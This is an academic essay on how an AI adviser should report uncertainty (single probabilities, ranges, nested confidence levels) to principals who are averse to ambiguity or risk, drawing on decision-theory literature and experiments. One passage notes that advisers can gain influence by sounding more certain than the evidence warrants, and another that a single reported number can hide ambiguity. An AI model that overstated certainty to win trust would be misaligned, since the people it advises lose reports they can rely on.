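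In *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025) suppose that an analyst sees how much a person consumes now and how much of each asset she holds at every set of prices. In one version of their theorem, the market must include a riskless asset and a risky one whose returns have the same distribution under every law she takes seriously. Neither asset is ambiguous, so how she divides money between them depends only on u. In that version, φ also governs how she trades consumption now against consumption later, so the analyst can infer it from her saving. The analyst can then infer μ from her demand for an ambiguous asset, provided the laws affect that demand in sufficiently different ways.

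That proviso can fail even when the analyst already knows u and φ. If u is logarithmic and the only ambiguous asset has the same expected logarithmic return under both laws, the investor has no reason to care which law is correct, and the analyst can learn nothing about μ from her purchases. A practical adviser would also see only a few trades at a few prices, far less evidence than the theorem assumes.

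Other methods recover less. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) infers the range of a person's second-order beliefs from how she mixes a bet on an event with a bet against it. The method finds the range accurately for someone so averse to ambiguity that she behaves almost as maxmin requires, but it gives only conservative bounds for someone moderately averse. Even an accurate range doesn't show how μ distributes its weight.

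*Calibrated Uncertainty* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2019) uses ranges of probability for a group of people instead of μ and φ. Suppose an urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and each ball has one of ten colours, but nobody knows which. Everyone in the group would rather bet on the numbers 1 to 7 than on the first five colours, and would rather bet on those colours than on the numbers 1 to 3. If 1 to 7 is replaced by 1 to 6, or 1 to 3 by 1 to 4, the most cautious and the boldest members no longer agree. The five colours therefore have a probability range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the whole group, and each person's place within that range shows her attitude. This requires that everyone perceives the same uncertainty and that the group includes a full spread of attitudes.

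Gul and Pesendorfer call this extra evidence unavoidable for anyone who wants to separate perception from attitude. Yet they also prove that one person's complete ranking of bets determines both, so a population is not strictly necessary. The proof relies on strong assumptions. There must be a rich supply of events with clear odds, the ranges must combine across events in a particular way, and the value of a bet must depend only on its range. The patient example in the previous section included no comparable assumptions, and the patient's bets on success and failure fitted both a narrow range and a wide one.

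The group method suits an admissions committee whose members read the same files, an example from Gul and Pesendorfer. The two would not expect it to suit voters judging a tax change, since experts may see clear odds where others see none. People who receive the same report from the same AI are closer to the committee, but only if they all believe the report. Their choices can test this, because two people whose rankings of bets imply different probability ranges for the same event do not perceive the same uncertainty, even if they received the same report.

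## What the AI has to report: a single number, a range or its confidence

If an AI reports a single probability and the adviser substitutes it for the principal's beliefs, the principal's attitude to ambiguity no longer has any effect, as in the example of Ellsberg's urn. The form of the report can therefore matter as much as the number in it, and someone has to choose that form.

### One number or a range

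Suppose the patient follows maxmin and can choose between the risky treatment and an established one with a known one-third chance of full recovery. If the AI reports that the risky treatment has a 0.4 chance of working, she takes it. If the AI reports a chance between 0.3 and 0.5, she judges the treatment by its worst case, 0.3, and declines it. Her utilities and her caution are the same in both cases, and 0.4 is the midpoint of the range.

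The AI may report a single number because its knowledge has removed the ambiguity. Suppose it has records of 10,000 similar patients, of whom 4,000 recovered. It is then like someone who has counted the balls in Ellsberg's urn. The patient still dislikes unknown odds, but these are known, and she takes the treatment for the same reason she would take a lottery with 40 winning tickets in 100.

A single number may hide the ambiguity that remains. Suppose the AI has records of only ten similar patients, of whom four recovered, and reports 0.4 because it can output only one number. The patient then accepts a treatment that she might decline if she knew how little evidence there was, so the AI has in effect replaced her caution about ambiguity with indifference to it.

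She cannot tell these cases apart if the AI reports only the number, but she could if it also reported how much new results would change that number. If eight of the next ten patients recover, the success rate moves from 0.4 to 0.4004 in the large set of records and to 0.6 in the small set.

Some AI systems might have no range to report. A strict Bayesian assigns a single probability to every event, however little evidence it has, so 0.4 would fully describe its belief. But if the AI has records of only ten patients, that number depends heavily on the probabilities it started from, which the patient may have no reason to accept.

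### An attitude to imprecise information

Most theories of ambiguity infer a person's range of probabilities from her choices. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) instead makes the information part of the theory. A person ranks pairs of an option f and a set P of probability distributions that the information allows. She evaluates f by its lowest expected utility over a set φ(P) that she selects from P. (This φ is unrelated to the ambiguity function in the smooth model.) P is objective, but how she selects from it is subjective, like her utilities.

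Further axioms lead to a formula that Ellsberg had already suggested in 1961:

V(P, f) = ε·(lowest expected utility of f over P) + (1 − ε)·(expected utility of f at the centre of P).

Here ε, a number from 0 to 1, is the person's degree of aversion to imprecision. At 1 she follows maxmin over every distribution the information allows, and at 0 she maximises expected utility. If P contains a single distribution, the formula gives its expected utility for every ε. Gajdos and colleagues see it as an advantage that their theory distinguishes a person who doesn't mind imprecision from a situation that has none. The patient could not make that distinction from the report of 0.4.

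An adviser can measure ε by describing a range to the patient and asking for a matching probability. Suppose he tells her that between 20 and 60 of 100 tickets win, and she finds this as good as exactly 30 of the 100 winning. Her match of 0.3 is halfway between the lowest chance, 0.2, and the centre, 0.4, so ε is 0.5. If the AI then reports a range of 0.3 to 0.5, the risky treatment is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35 to her, and she chooses it over the known one-third chance. A patient with an ε above two thirds would choose the known chance.

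This avoids the difficulty with the patient's narrow and wide descriptions, because the adviser states the range instead of having to infer it. Giraud and Tallon, in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste*, argue that describing the available information explicitly is crucial for identifying and measuring a person's attitude to imprecision. The method assumes that she believes the description and that her ε is the same for tickets and for an AI's report.

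A range for one event may still be too little information. Suppose a person can bet on drawing a black ball from an urn with two possible colours or from one with five, and the proportions are completely unknown. The chance of black is anywhere from 0 to 1 in both urns, but the centre of the set of possible colour distributions gives black a probability of 1/2 with two colours and 1/5 with five. Gajdos and colleagues allow the person to value the two bets differently. With ε = 0.5, the bet is worth 0.25 with two colours and 0.10 with five.

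This could matter for an AI that knows nothing about a new treatment. If the AI lists the possibilities as recovery and no recovery, the treatment is worth 0.25 to the patient. If it lists recovery and four kinds of failure, the treatment is worth 0.10. A patient with a known 0.2 chance of recovery elsewhere would accept the new treatment after the first report and decline it after the second.

### Who chooses the width

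The evidence rarely determines how wide a range should be. Suppose the AI has records of 100 similar patients, of whom 40 recovered. A standard way to turn these records into a range is to compute a confidence interval, which is designed to contain the true recovery rate in a chosen share of repeated samples. The table shows how that choice affects the patient who follows maxmin.

| Share of samples covered | Range reported | Worth of the risky treatment | Against a known one-third chance |
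|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.37 | takes it |
| 80% | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.34 | takes it |
| 95% | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 | declines it |
| 99% | 0.27 to 0.53 | 0.27 | declines it |

Her decision changes at a confidence level of about 83%. The records give no reason to choose a level above or below that, so whoever sets the level makes the decision for her.

Philosophers have long argued over whether choices of this kind are value judgments. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be, so we should ask for stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists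 need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Taking probabilities from an AI rests on the same idea.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, and has to judge whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey has a good answer if the principal maximises expected utility, because she needs only the best estimate and the strength of the evidence behind it doesn't affect her choice. If she is averse to ambiguity, it does affect her choice, and Rudner's question becomes how wide the reported range should be.

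Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid value judgments in their advice by stating their uncertainty openly and hedging their findings until no reasonable person would doubt them. If 40 of 100 patients recovered, an AI could follow this advice by reporting a chance of recovery between 0.2 and 0.6. But the patient who follows maxmin would then value the treatment at 0.2 and turn it down for almost anything else. Betz could answer that this result comes from her own caution, not from the AI's values. That seems fair if she knows that the AI has drawn the range so wide. If she takes it for the range of serious possibilities, she will apply more caution than she means to.

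Katie Steele agreed in 2012 that Rudner's critics had found a weakness in his argument, but she defended his conclusion on other grounds. Advisers have to report in a form that decision makers can use, often a fixed scale, and their beliefs may not fit it. When they don't fit, advisers have to choose which way to misreport, and should consider how bad each mistake would be. Her argument applies closely to AI advisers, because a developer usually fixes the form of the output before any patient asks a question. Under a rule such as "always report the 95% range", the AI doesn't have to make a value judgment in each case, because the developer has already made one for all patients.

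### What the evidence settles and what it leaves open

If no width for a range is neutral, an adviser might instead report which comparisons the evidence settles. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a person by two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if they cannot convince her that she is wrong. The objective relation may leave options unranked, but the subjective relation has to rank them all because she must eventually choose.

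Their axioms connect both relations to one utility function and one set of priors. Like the unambiguous preferences of Ghirardato and colleagues, the objective relation ranks two options only when the ranking is the same under every prior in the set. The subjective relation is maxmin, ranking options by their lowest expected utility over the same set. Two conditions link the relations. Consistency requires her to accept every objective ranking. Caution requires her to prefer an option with known odds to an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good.

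Suppose the AI reports that the risky treatment's chance of recovery is between 0.3 and 0.5. That range is enough to rank the treatment above a known 0.25 chance and below a known 0.55 chance, but not to rank it against a known one-third chance. An adviser could leave that last comparison to the principal.

This is a promising place to divide the work between the AI and the principal, because her attitude to ambiguity matters only in how she completes the ranking. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency and discuss dropping it. Consistency alone allows her to apply maxmin to any smaller set within the range, as Gajdos and colleagues propose, or to pick a single probability from it. If the evidence supports a range of 0.3 to 0.5 and the AI reports 0.4, it has completed the ranking for her as if there were no ambiguity.

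However, the line depends on the width of the range. With the records of 100 patients, the 80% range is enough to show that the risky treatment is better than a known one-third chance, but the 95% range is not. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and they compare it to choosing a significance level in a statistical test. The adviser's choice of level determines how much is left for the principal to decide, so he should at least tell her which level he used.

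### Confidence that depends on the stakes

An AI can avoid choosing one width by reporting several ranges, each with its own level of confidence. The principal then needs a rule for deciding which range to act on. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends an account in which a person's decisions depend on both her beliefs and her confidence in them, represented together by nested sets of priors. The smallest set represents everything she is inclined to believe, including things she holds with little confidence, and each larger set keeps only the beliefs in which she is more confident. Her attitude of cautiousness determines which set she uses at each level of stakes. In the simplest version, she applies maxmin to that set.

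Suppose the patient uses the confidence intervals in the table as her nested sets. For a mild rash, she might act on the 50% range. The risky treatment is then worth 0.37, and she takes it over the known one-third chance. For heart disease, she might insist on the 95% range and decline a treatment with the same record. Under maxmin with one fixed range, she would have to make the same choice in both cases.

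Under this rule, the AI reports the nested ranges, which describe the evidence, and the principal supplies her utilities and her cautiousness, so no one has to choose a width for her. But she has to supply more than a single number like ε, because the AI needs to know how she measures the stakes and how her demand for confidence rises with them. The AI's levels of confidence must also have a fixed meaning, or the same cautiousness will correspond to a different amount of evidence each time.

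Climate scientists already report in roughly this way. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives the example of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of how far the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C and virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, and medium confidence that warming is very likely to be below 5°C.

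In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A planner who needs only medium confidence can use all these statements, and the chance of more than 5°C is then at most 10%. If the stakes lead her to require high confidence, she has to set the last statement aside, and the chance could be as high as 34%.

### The same range from different advisers

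All these proposals assume that a person responds to a probability in the same way wherever it comes from. Psychologists and economists have found that people often don't, a pattern they call *source dependence*. For example, someone may respond differently to the same probability when it concerns domestic shares than when it concerns foreign shares.

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested whether this also happens with expert advice. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a possible loss of €1,000, with two experts estimating its probability. The experts either agreed on a precise probability, agreed on a range extending 0.1 on either side of it, or disagreed, with each giving a precise number at opposite ends of that range. The students chose repeatedly between the uncertain loss and a sure loss until the researchers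 found the sure loss they considered equally bad. From these answers, the researchers calculated matching probabilities, the known chances of losing €1,000 that the students would consider as bad as the uncertain loss.

| Experts' estimates | Matching probability if both give the range | Matching probability if each gives one end | ε implied by the agreed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
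| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.4 |

When both experts put the chance of loss between 0 and 0.2, the students treated it almost as if it were 0.2. When one expert was sure there was no risk and the other put the chance at 0.2, the students treated it as 0.06. On average, they would accept a sure loss of €221 to avoid the risk when both experts gave the range, €146 when the chance was known to be 0.1, and €102 when the experts disagreed.

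The last column applies the formula of Gajdos and colleagues to the averages, with the highest chance of loss as the worst case. No single ε fits, because the students were nearly as cautious as possible about the range from 0 to 0.2 but treated the range from 0.8 to 1 more favourably than its midpoint, which an ε between 0 and 1 does not allow. The departures from the midpoint are statistically clear for the agreed ranges at the two extremes, but not for the three middle rows. Baillon and colleagues attribute this pattern to two separate tendencies, a dislike of ambiguity and an insensitivity that makes people treat all uncertain chances as closer to fifty-fifty. An adviser who measured only the dislike of ambiguity would mispredict choices about rare and nearly certain events.

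Baillon and colleagues suspected that beliefs explained the difference for conflicting experts. An expert who reports a probability of 0 or 1 seems sure, so the students may have believed that expert more. In a second experiment, 63 students in Rotterdam also gave their own best estimates of the probability, and the researchers dropped two whose answers were erratic. For agreed ranges, the estimates matched the midpoints, so the students' caution did not come from their beliefs. When one expert reported 0.8 and the other 1, the average estimate was 0.91, slightly above the midpoint of 0.9. This supports the explanation, though the effect is small. At the low extreme, students again treated an agreed range as a greater risk than a conflict.

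Both experiments paid a flat fee for hypothetical choices, and the experts weren't AI systems, so their numerical results may not carry over to AI advice. The results still give an adviser reason to measure a principal's attitude with reports from the AI the principal will use, instead of with urns or lottery tickets. They also suggest that advisers can gain influence by sounding certain. Baillon and colleagues conclude that whoever employs experts should reward honest reports, and the same applies to developers who train AI systems on users' reactions.

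An AI often has to combine sources that disagree, such as two studies with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. It could report their average, a range or the disagreement itself. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, argue that combining expert opinions before the decision causes a substantial loss, because the decision maker can no longer apply both her attitude to conflict among experts and her attitude to imprecision.

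### Doubt about the AI

The principal may also doubt the AI, which adds ambiguity to whatever it reports. Suppose the patient thinks the true chance could be up to 0.1 higher or lower than any number the AI gives. A report of 0.4 then leaves her with a range of 0.3 to 0.5, and under maxmin she declines the treatment. Strict belief substitution would override her doubt. But if the AI's range already allows for its own errors, adding her margin of 0.1 would count the same doubt twice. The AI should therefore state which errors its range covers.

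A track record can reduce this doubt. An AI is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 0.4 happen 40% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. But if 40% of all patients recover, an AI that reports 0.4 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't distinguish patients with good chances from those with bad ones.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate calibration from *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes. Developers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the reported numbers, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. Across several benchmark tasks, Li and Steyvers found that language models varied widely in sensitivity and that more accurate models were not always more sensitive.

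They also derive a formula for how often a person is right if she follows the AI only when its confidence indicates that it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone. An AI that is right 80% of the time, but gives a correct answer higher confidence than a mistake in only 64% of comparisons, raises her to 81%. An AI that is right only 70% of the time, but gives the correct answer higher confidence in 92% of comparisons, raises her to 84%. In an online experiment, 110 people judged which colour of moving dots was most common, with help from AI systems that differed in accuracy and in sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence separated correct answers from mistakes. Greater sensitivity improved people's decisions.

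Ranges are harder to check than single numbers. An AI that always reports a range from 0 to 1 is never wrong. Statisticians have scoring rules under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no rule that gives a single numerical score can do this for lower and upper probabilities. A developer can reward narrow ranges and penalise misses, but then has to decide how much precision is worth one miss, which again raises Rudner's question about how serious a mistake would be.

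If the principal cannot establish how good the AI is, she can look for a way of using it that is safe whatever its quality. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who has her own forecast and an AI's forecast but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. It looks for rules that use the AI's forecast and do at least as well as ignoring it under every possibility she takes seriously, and better under at least one. This criterion is close to the objective relation of Gilboa and colleagues, applied to ways of using advice.

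Their rule first removes the part of the AI's forecast that she could have predicted from her own. It then adds a fraction of what remains to her forecast, and the fraction is small enough to be safe in the worst case. If the AI's quality were known, any new information in its forecast would help her. When the quality is unknown, such a rule exists only if

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error),

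where δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that she considers possible, and γ is the highest covariance between the AI's errors and her own. If half the variance in her forecasts is error, δ must be more than twice γ. If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any δ above zero is enough.

Byun and Wilder tested the condition with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96. Part of this may come from the yes-or-no form of the questions, since two forecasters who answered 0.5 to everything would make identical errors whatever they knew. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They tried six ways of prompting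 on ForecastBench and four on the social science experiments, some of which told the model to disagree or to look for what others had missed. The correlation was negative only with contrarian prompting on the social science experiments.

The gains were therefore small. On ForecastBench, the mean squared error was 0.514 for the raw human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, so if Byun and Wilder used that scale, neither set of forecasts was well calibrated. The best rescaling of the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts with the safe rule did not change it. In the social science experiments, where the model did worse than people, the rule reduced the error from 0.0052 to 0.0051.

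A similar rule covers choices between acting and not acting. In the patient's case, taking the risky treatment means giving up a known one-third chance of recovery. Under the rule, she takes the treatment if even a pessimistic reading of both forecasts puts her chance of recovery with it above one third, and declines it if even an optimistic reading puts that chance below one third. Otherwise she follows her own judgment.

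## Sequences of decisions and new information

Every example so far has been a single choice, but an AI adviser or agent may handle thousands of choices for one principal. Even with its own probabilities and the principal's utilities and risk function r, the AI needs to know whether r applies to each decision separately or to all of them together.

### One gamble or two

Suppose the principal's utility is linear in money and r(p) = p². A coin flip offers her a gain of $250 or a loss of $100. By the risk-weighted formula, it is worth

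−100 + r(½) × 350 = −12.5,

so she refuses it. Now suppose she can take two such bets on separate coins. Taken as one package, they lose $200 with probability ¼, gain $150 with probability ½ and gain $500 with probability ¼. The package is worth

−200 + r(¾) × 350 + r(¼) × 350 = 18.75,

so she accepts it. An adviser who considers her bets one at a time tells her to decline both, and an adviser who considers them together tells her to accept both. The two advisers agree on every probability, every utility and r itself.

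The gap widens as the package grows.

| Independent bets in the package | Value of the package | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 442 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 6,514 | 65.1 |

The value per bet approaches the average gain, $75, so someone who applies r to very large packages behaves almost as if she were risk-neutral. This depends on the bets being independent. If both bets paid out on the same coin, the package would be worth −200 + ¼ × 700 = −25, and she would refuse it.

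Expected utility theory allows less difference between a person's attitude to a single bet and her attitude to a series of them. Paul Samuelson showed in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she might reach must also refuse any fixed number of such bets.

### Acting for a user or for a designer

The right scope may depend on whom an AI system acts for, a question that Thoma (2022) calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent might act for an individual user, who rarely meets a given risky situation, or for a designer or regulator, whose one decision determines how thousands of copies will behave. Thoma argues that how much risk the agent should take depends on which of them it acts for.

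In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Someone who values every life equally and has the risk function r(p) = p² would also choose it, because they would value the risky rescue at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than the one life saved for certain.

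But if a regulator has to settle a hundred independent cases of this kind at once, always taking the risk saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always playing safe, and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that playing safe is then unreasonable. With r(p) = p², the regulator already prefers the risky policy when considering three rescues together, because it is then worth 3.09 lives and the safe policy is worth 3.

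Thoma's other case is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people behind. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but she expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying kills 300 people on average. Always changing kills 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. A designer should therefore have the car change lanes.

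The car example supports Thoma's argument less well than the rescue centre example does. A person with r(p) = p² would change lanes even in a single case, because r increases the weight on both small chances of disaster by nearly the same factor. With r(p) = pᵏ, a person would stay in the lane only if k were above about 480. People who would stay may think that a crash with two deaths is much more than twice as bad as a crash with one. If they think it is more than three times as bad, staying is also better over all 100,000 cases, and the framing makes no difference. Thoma rules this out by assuming that badness is proportional to the number of deaths, but then only an extreme risk attitude favours staying.

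Thoma responds to several reasons why the framing might not matter. Users might themselves want a common setting, since cars that coordinate can prevent traffic jams and selfish settings can leave everyone worse off. But in her cases the risks that one car faces do not depend on how other cars behave, so a risk-averse user gains nothing by accepting the designer's setting. Others hold that designers and users share responsibility, which suggests that the agent could act for both. Thoma answers that someone still has to choose one framing before working out what the car should do. It then seems unfair to blame the user for choices that make sense only in the designer's framing, or the designer for choices that make sense only in the user's. She also denies that refusing one gamble while accepting a hundred is inconsistent here, because the user and the designer face different problems.

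She allows that a user who often faces the same risk may have reason to be risk neutral as well. An AI agent that makes many small purchases or investments for one person is in that position, so the question of scope arises even when it is clear whom the agent serves.

### Planning one thing and later preferring another

Considering bets together creates a new difficulty when they come one after the other. Suppose the principal can see the result of the first coin flip before deciding on the second. She has four plans that begin with taking the first bet.

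| Plan | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Play once and stop | −12.5 |
| Play twice, whatever happens | 18.75 |
| Play again only after a win | −15.6 |
| Play again only after a loss | 21.9 |

The best plan is to play again only after a loss. Suppose she follows it and loses $100. If she stops now, she has −100. If she plays again, she will end with −200 or 150, which she values at −200 + ¼ × 350 = −112.5. She would now rather stop, even though she had planned for this loss. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

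Her decision weights explain the reversal. The second bet wins $250 or loses $100, so it is worth taking if the weight on winning is more than 0.4 times the weight on losing. At the outset, the weights on winning and losing the second bet after a first loss are 0.3125 and 0.4375, a ratio of about 0.71, so the bet is worth taking. Once she has lost the first bet, winning it is no longer possible, and the weights become 0.25 and 0.75. The ratio falls to about 0.33, so the bet is no longer worth taking. For an expected-utility maximiser, the first loss would raise both weights in the same proportion, so her preference would not change.

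Ambiguity-averse people can also reverse their plans, as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows with a version of Ellsberg's urn. With the 90 balls described earlier, a person who follows maxmin and considers every split of black and yellow possible values "black or yellow" at 2/3 of the prize and "red or yellow" at only 1/3, so she bets on "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball, tells her that it is not yellow, and lets her choose again. If she updates every prior by Bayes's rule, the chance of red is now at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero, so she switches to red.

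### Declining free information

A person who can foresee such a reversal may prefer not to receive the information that would cause it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) illustrate this in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* with a smaller version of Allais's lottery. A person with linear utility and r(p) = p² can have $1,000 for certain, or a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2–11 and $1,000 on tickets 12–100. She values the lottery at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she takes the certain $1,000.

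Now suppose she can find out for free, before choosing, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she will take it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which she values at 990.1, so she declines it and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone who will use it properly. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved a converse. Expected utility requires *independence*, which means that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when there is the same chance that a third lottery will replace either one. Wakker showed that anyone who violates independence will, in some situation, turn down free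 information. The ticket example is one such situation. The ticket holder prefers the risky option if she knows her ticket is among the first eleven, but the safe option if it could also be one of the other 89, which pay $1,000 whichever option she chooses. She therefore prefers not to learn which group her ticket is in, because the answer could make her switch.

Wakker considered the objection that real people avoid information for other reasons, such as fear of bad news, and replied that an analyst should include those reasons in the description of the problem. He also said that his argument assumes only that people can foresee what they will choose later, not that they will keep to their plans. He took the result as support for independence, though he conceded that his defence might look circular.

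Buchak, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), accepts that declining can be rational and attributes this to the risk of misleading evidence, which leads someone to a choice that turns out worse than the one she would otherwise have made. In the ticket example, the news misleads her if she holds ticket 1, because she then gets nothing instead of $1,000. It helps her if she holds one of tickets 2–11. The news is ten times as likely to help as to mislead, and $1,000 is at stake either way. But r(p) = p² gives the loss a weight of 0.0199 and the gain a weight of 0.01, so the risk of being misled outweighs the benefit.

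Buchak suggested that such a person might still have a duty as an inquirer to look at the evidence, even if doing so does not serve her practical goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow object that if she may weigh risks with r when pursuing money, she may also do so when pursuing accurate beliefs. They prove that avoiding evidence can then be the better way to pursue accuracy.

Information hurts the person with Ellsberg's urn more. If she will be told whether the ball is yellow, she knows she will end up betting on "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 of the prize to her instead of 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, since a statistician should be embarrassed to refuse free data.

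### Forecasts that arrive in stages

An AI adviser often revises its forecasts as results come in. Suppose it gives the patient's risky treatment a 0.4 chance of success, and a free test tomorrow is equally likely to raise that forecast to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. With r(p) = p², the patient would take the risky treatment at 0.6, where it is worth 0.36, and the safe one at 0.2.

Whether she should take the test depends on when the adviser applies r. He can apply it once, to the overall chances of full, partial and no recovery under each plan. Or he can apply it twice, first to value her position after each test result and then to the even chance between those two values.

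| | r applied once to the whole plan | r applied at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment, no test | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Test, then the treatment she prefers | 0.2275 | 0.2775 |
| Test, then the risky treatment whatever the result | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Given the same forecasts, utilities and risk function r, an adviser who applies r once tells her to skip the test, and one who applies it at each stage tells her to take it.

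In the last row, the risky treatment loses a quarter of its value when the news arrives in two parts, although the overall chance of recovery is 0.4 with or without the test. Real people seem to react similarly. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to risk when they see it resolved gradually. An AI that updates a patient every day might therefore make her more cautious about a treatment than an AI that reports once, even if every forecast is accurate. She would also no longer find the treatment equivalent to a lottery with 40 winning tickets in 100, and that equivalence made belief substitution easy to understand under risk-weighted utility.

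### Remedies and their costs

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, describes the remedies for ambiguity-averse people as a choice of what to give up. No theory can do all three of these things in full: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make later choices depend only on what may still happen, and guarantee that people carry out the plans they preferred at the outset.

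Applied economists most often restrict the attitudes with a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published for maxmin in 2003. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) explain it in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*. A set of priors is *rectangular* for a piece of news if it contains every combination of the probabilities it allows for the news and the probabilities it allows after each possible answer. The worst case over such a set is the same whether a person works it out at the beginning or stage by stage, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

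Few sets of priors are rectangular, and making them so can distort the evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1. Given that it is not yellow, the chance that it is red also lies between 1/3 and 1. The rectangular set combines these freely, so it lets the chance of red be anything from 1/9 to 1, although it is known to be 1/3. The worst-case chance of winning a bet on "black or yellow" is then 0, while for "red or yellow" it is still 1/3. The person is now consistent over time, but she no longer prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which is one of the two preferences in Ellsberg's example. An AI that supplied this set would be including probabilities of red that are known to be wrong.

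The set also depends on the order in which she receives information. If she were going to learn first whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular. An adviser would therefore have to fix in advance which facts it will report and when. For the smooth ambiguity model, Savochkin and colleagues prove that the conditions are stricter still. Unless the ambiguity is confined to one stage, the second-order belief must meet a further condition and the function φ must have an exponential form, which rules out the square root in the patient's example.

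Another remedy is to stick to the plan. The coin-flipper who has lost $100 plays again because she decided to at the outset, and the person with the urn keeps her bet on black. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed updating rules that support this for ambiguity-averse people, in effect by dropping the priors that would make them change their minds. The drawback is that later choices can depend on things that no longer matter.

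In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, a person who follows maxmin can pay 3 units of utility before the draw to add a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, she then chooses between a bet of 10 on red and a bet of 10 on black. Her best plan is to pay and bet on black, which is worth 20/3 − 3 = 3.67. If the price is 4, her best plan is to keep her money and bet on red, which is worth 3.33. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice in both cases, apart from what she has already paid, but to keep to her plans she has to bet on black in one case and on red in the other. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, she does this after paying by ignoring every composition with fewer than 15 black balls. Siniscalchi replies that this is what the approach intends, but he shares some of the misgivings, because the same news can leave a person perceiving different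 amounts of ambiguity. The rule is also awkward for belief substitution, since an adviser would have to narrow the AI's range to fit a plan.

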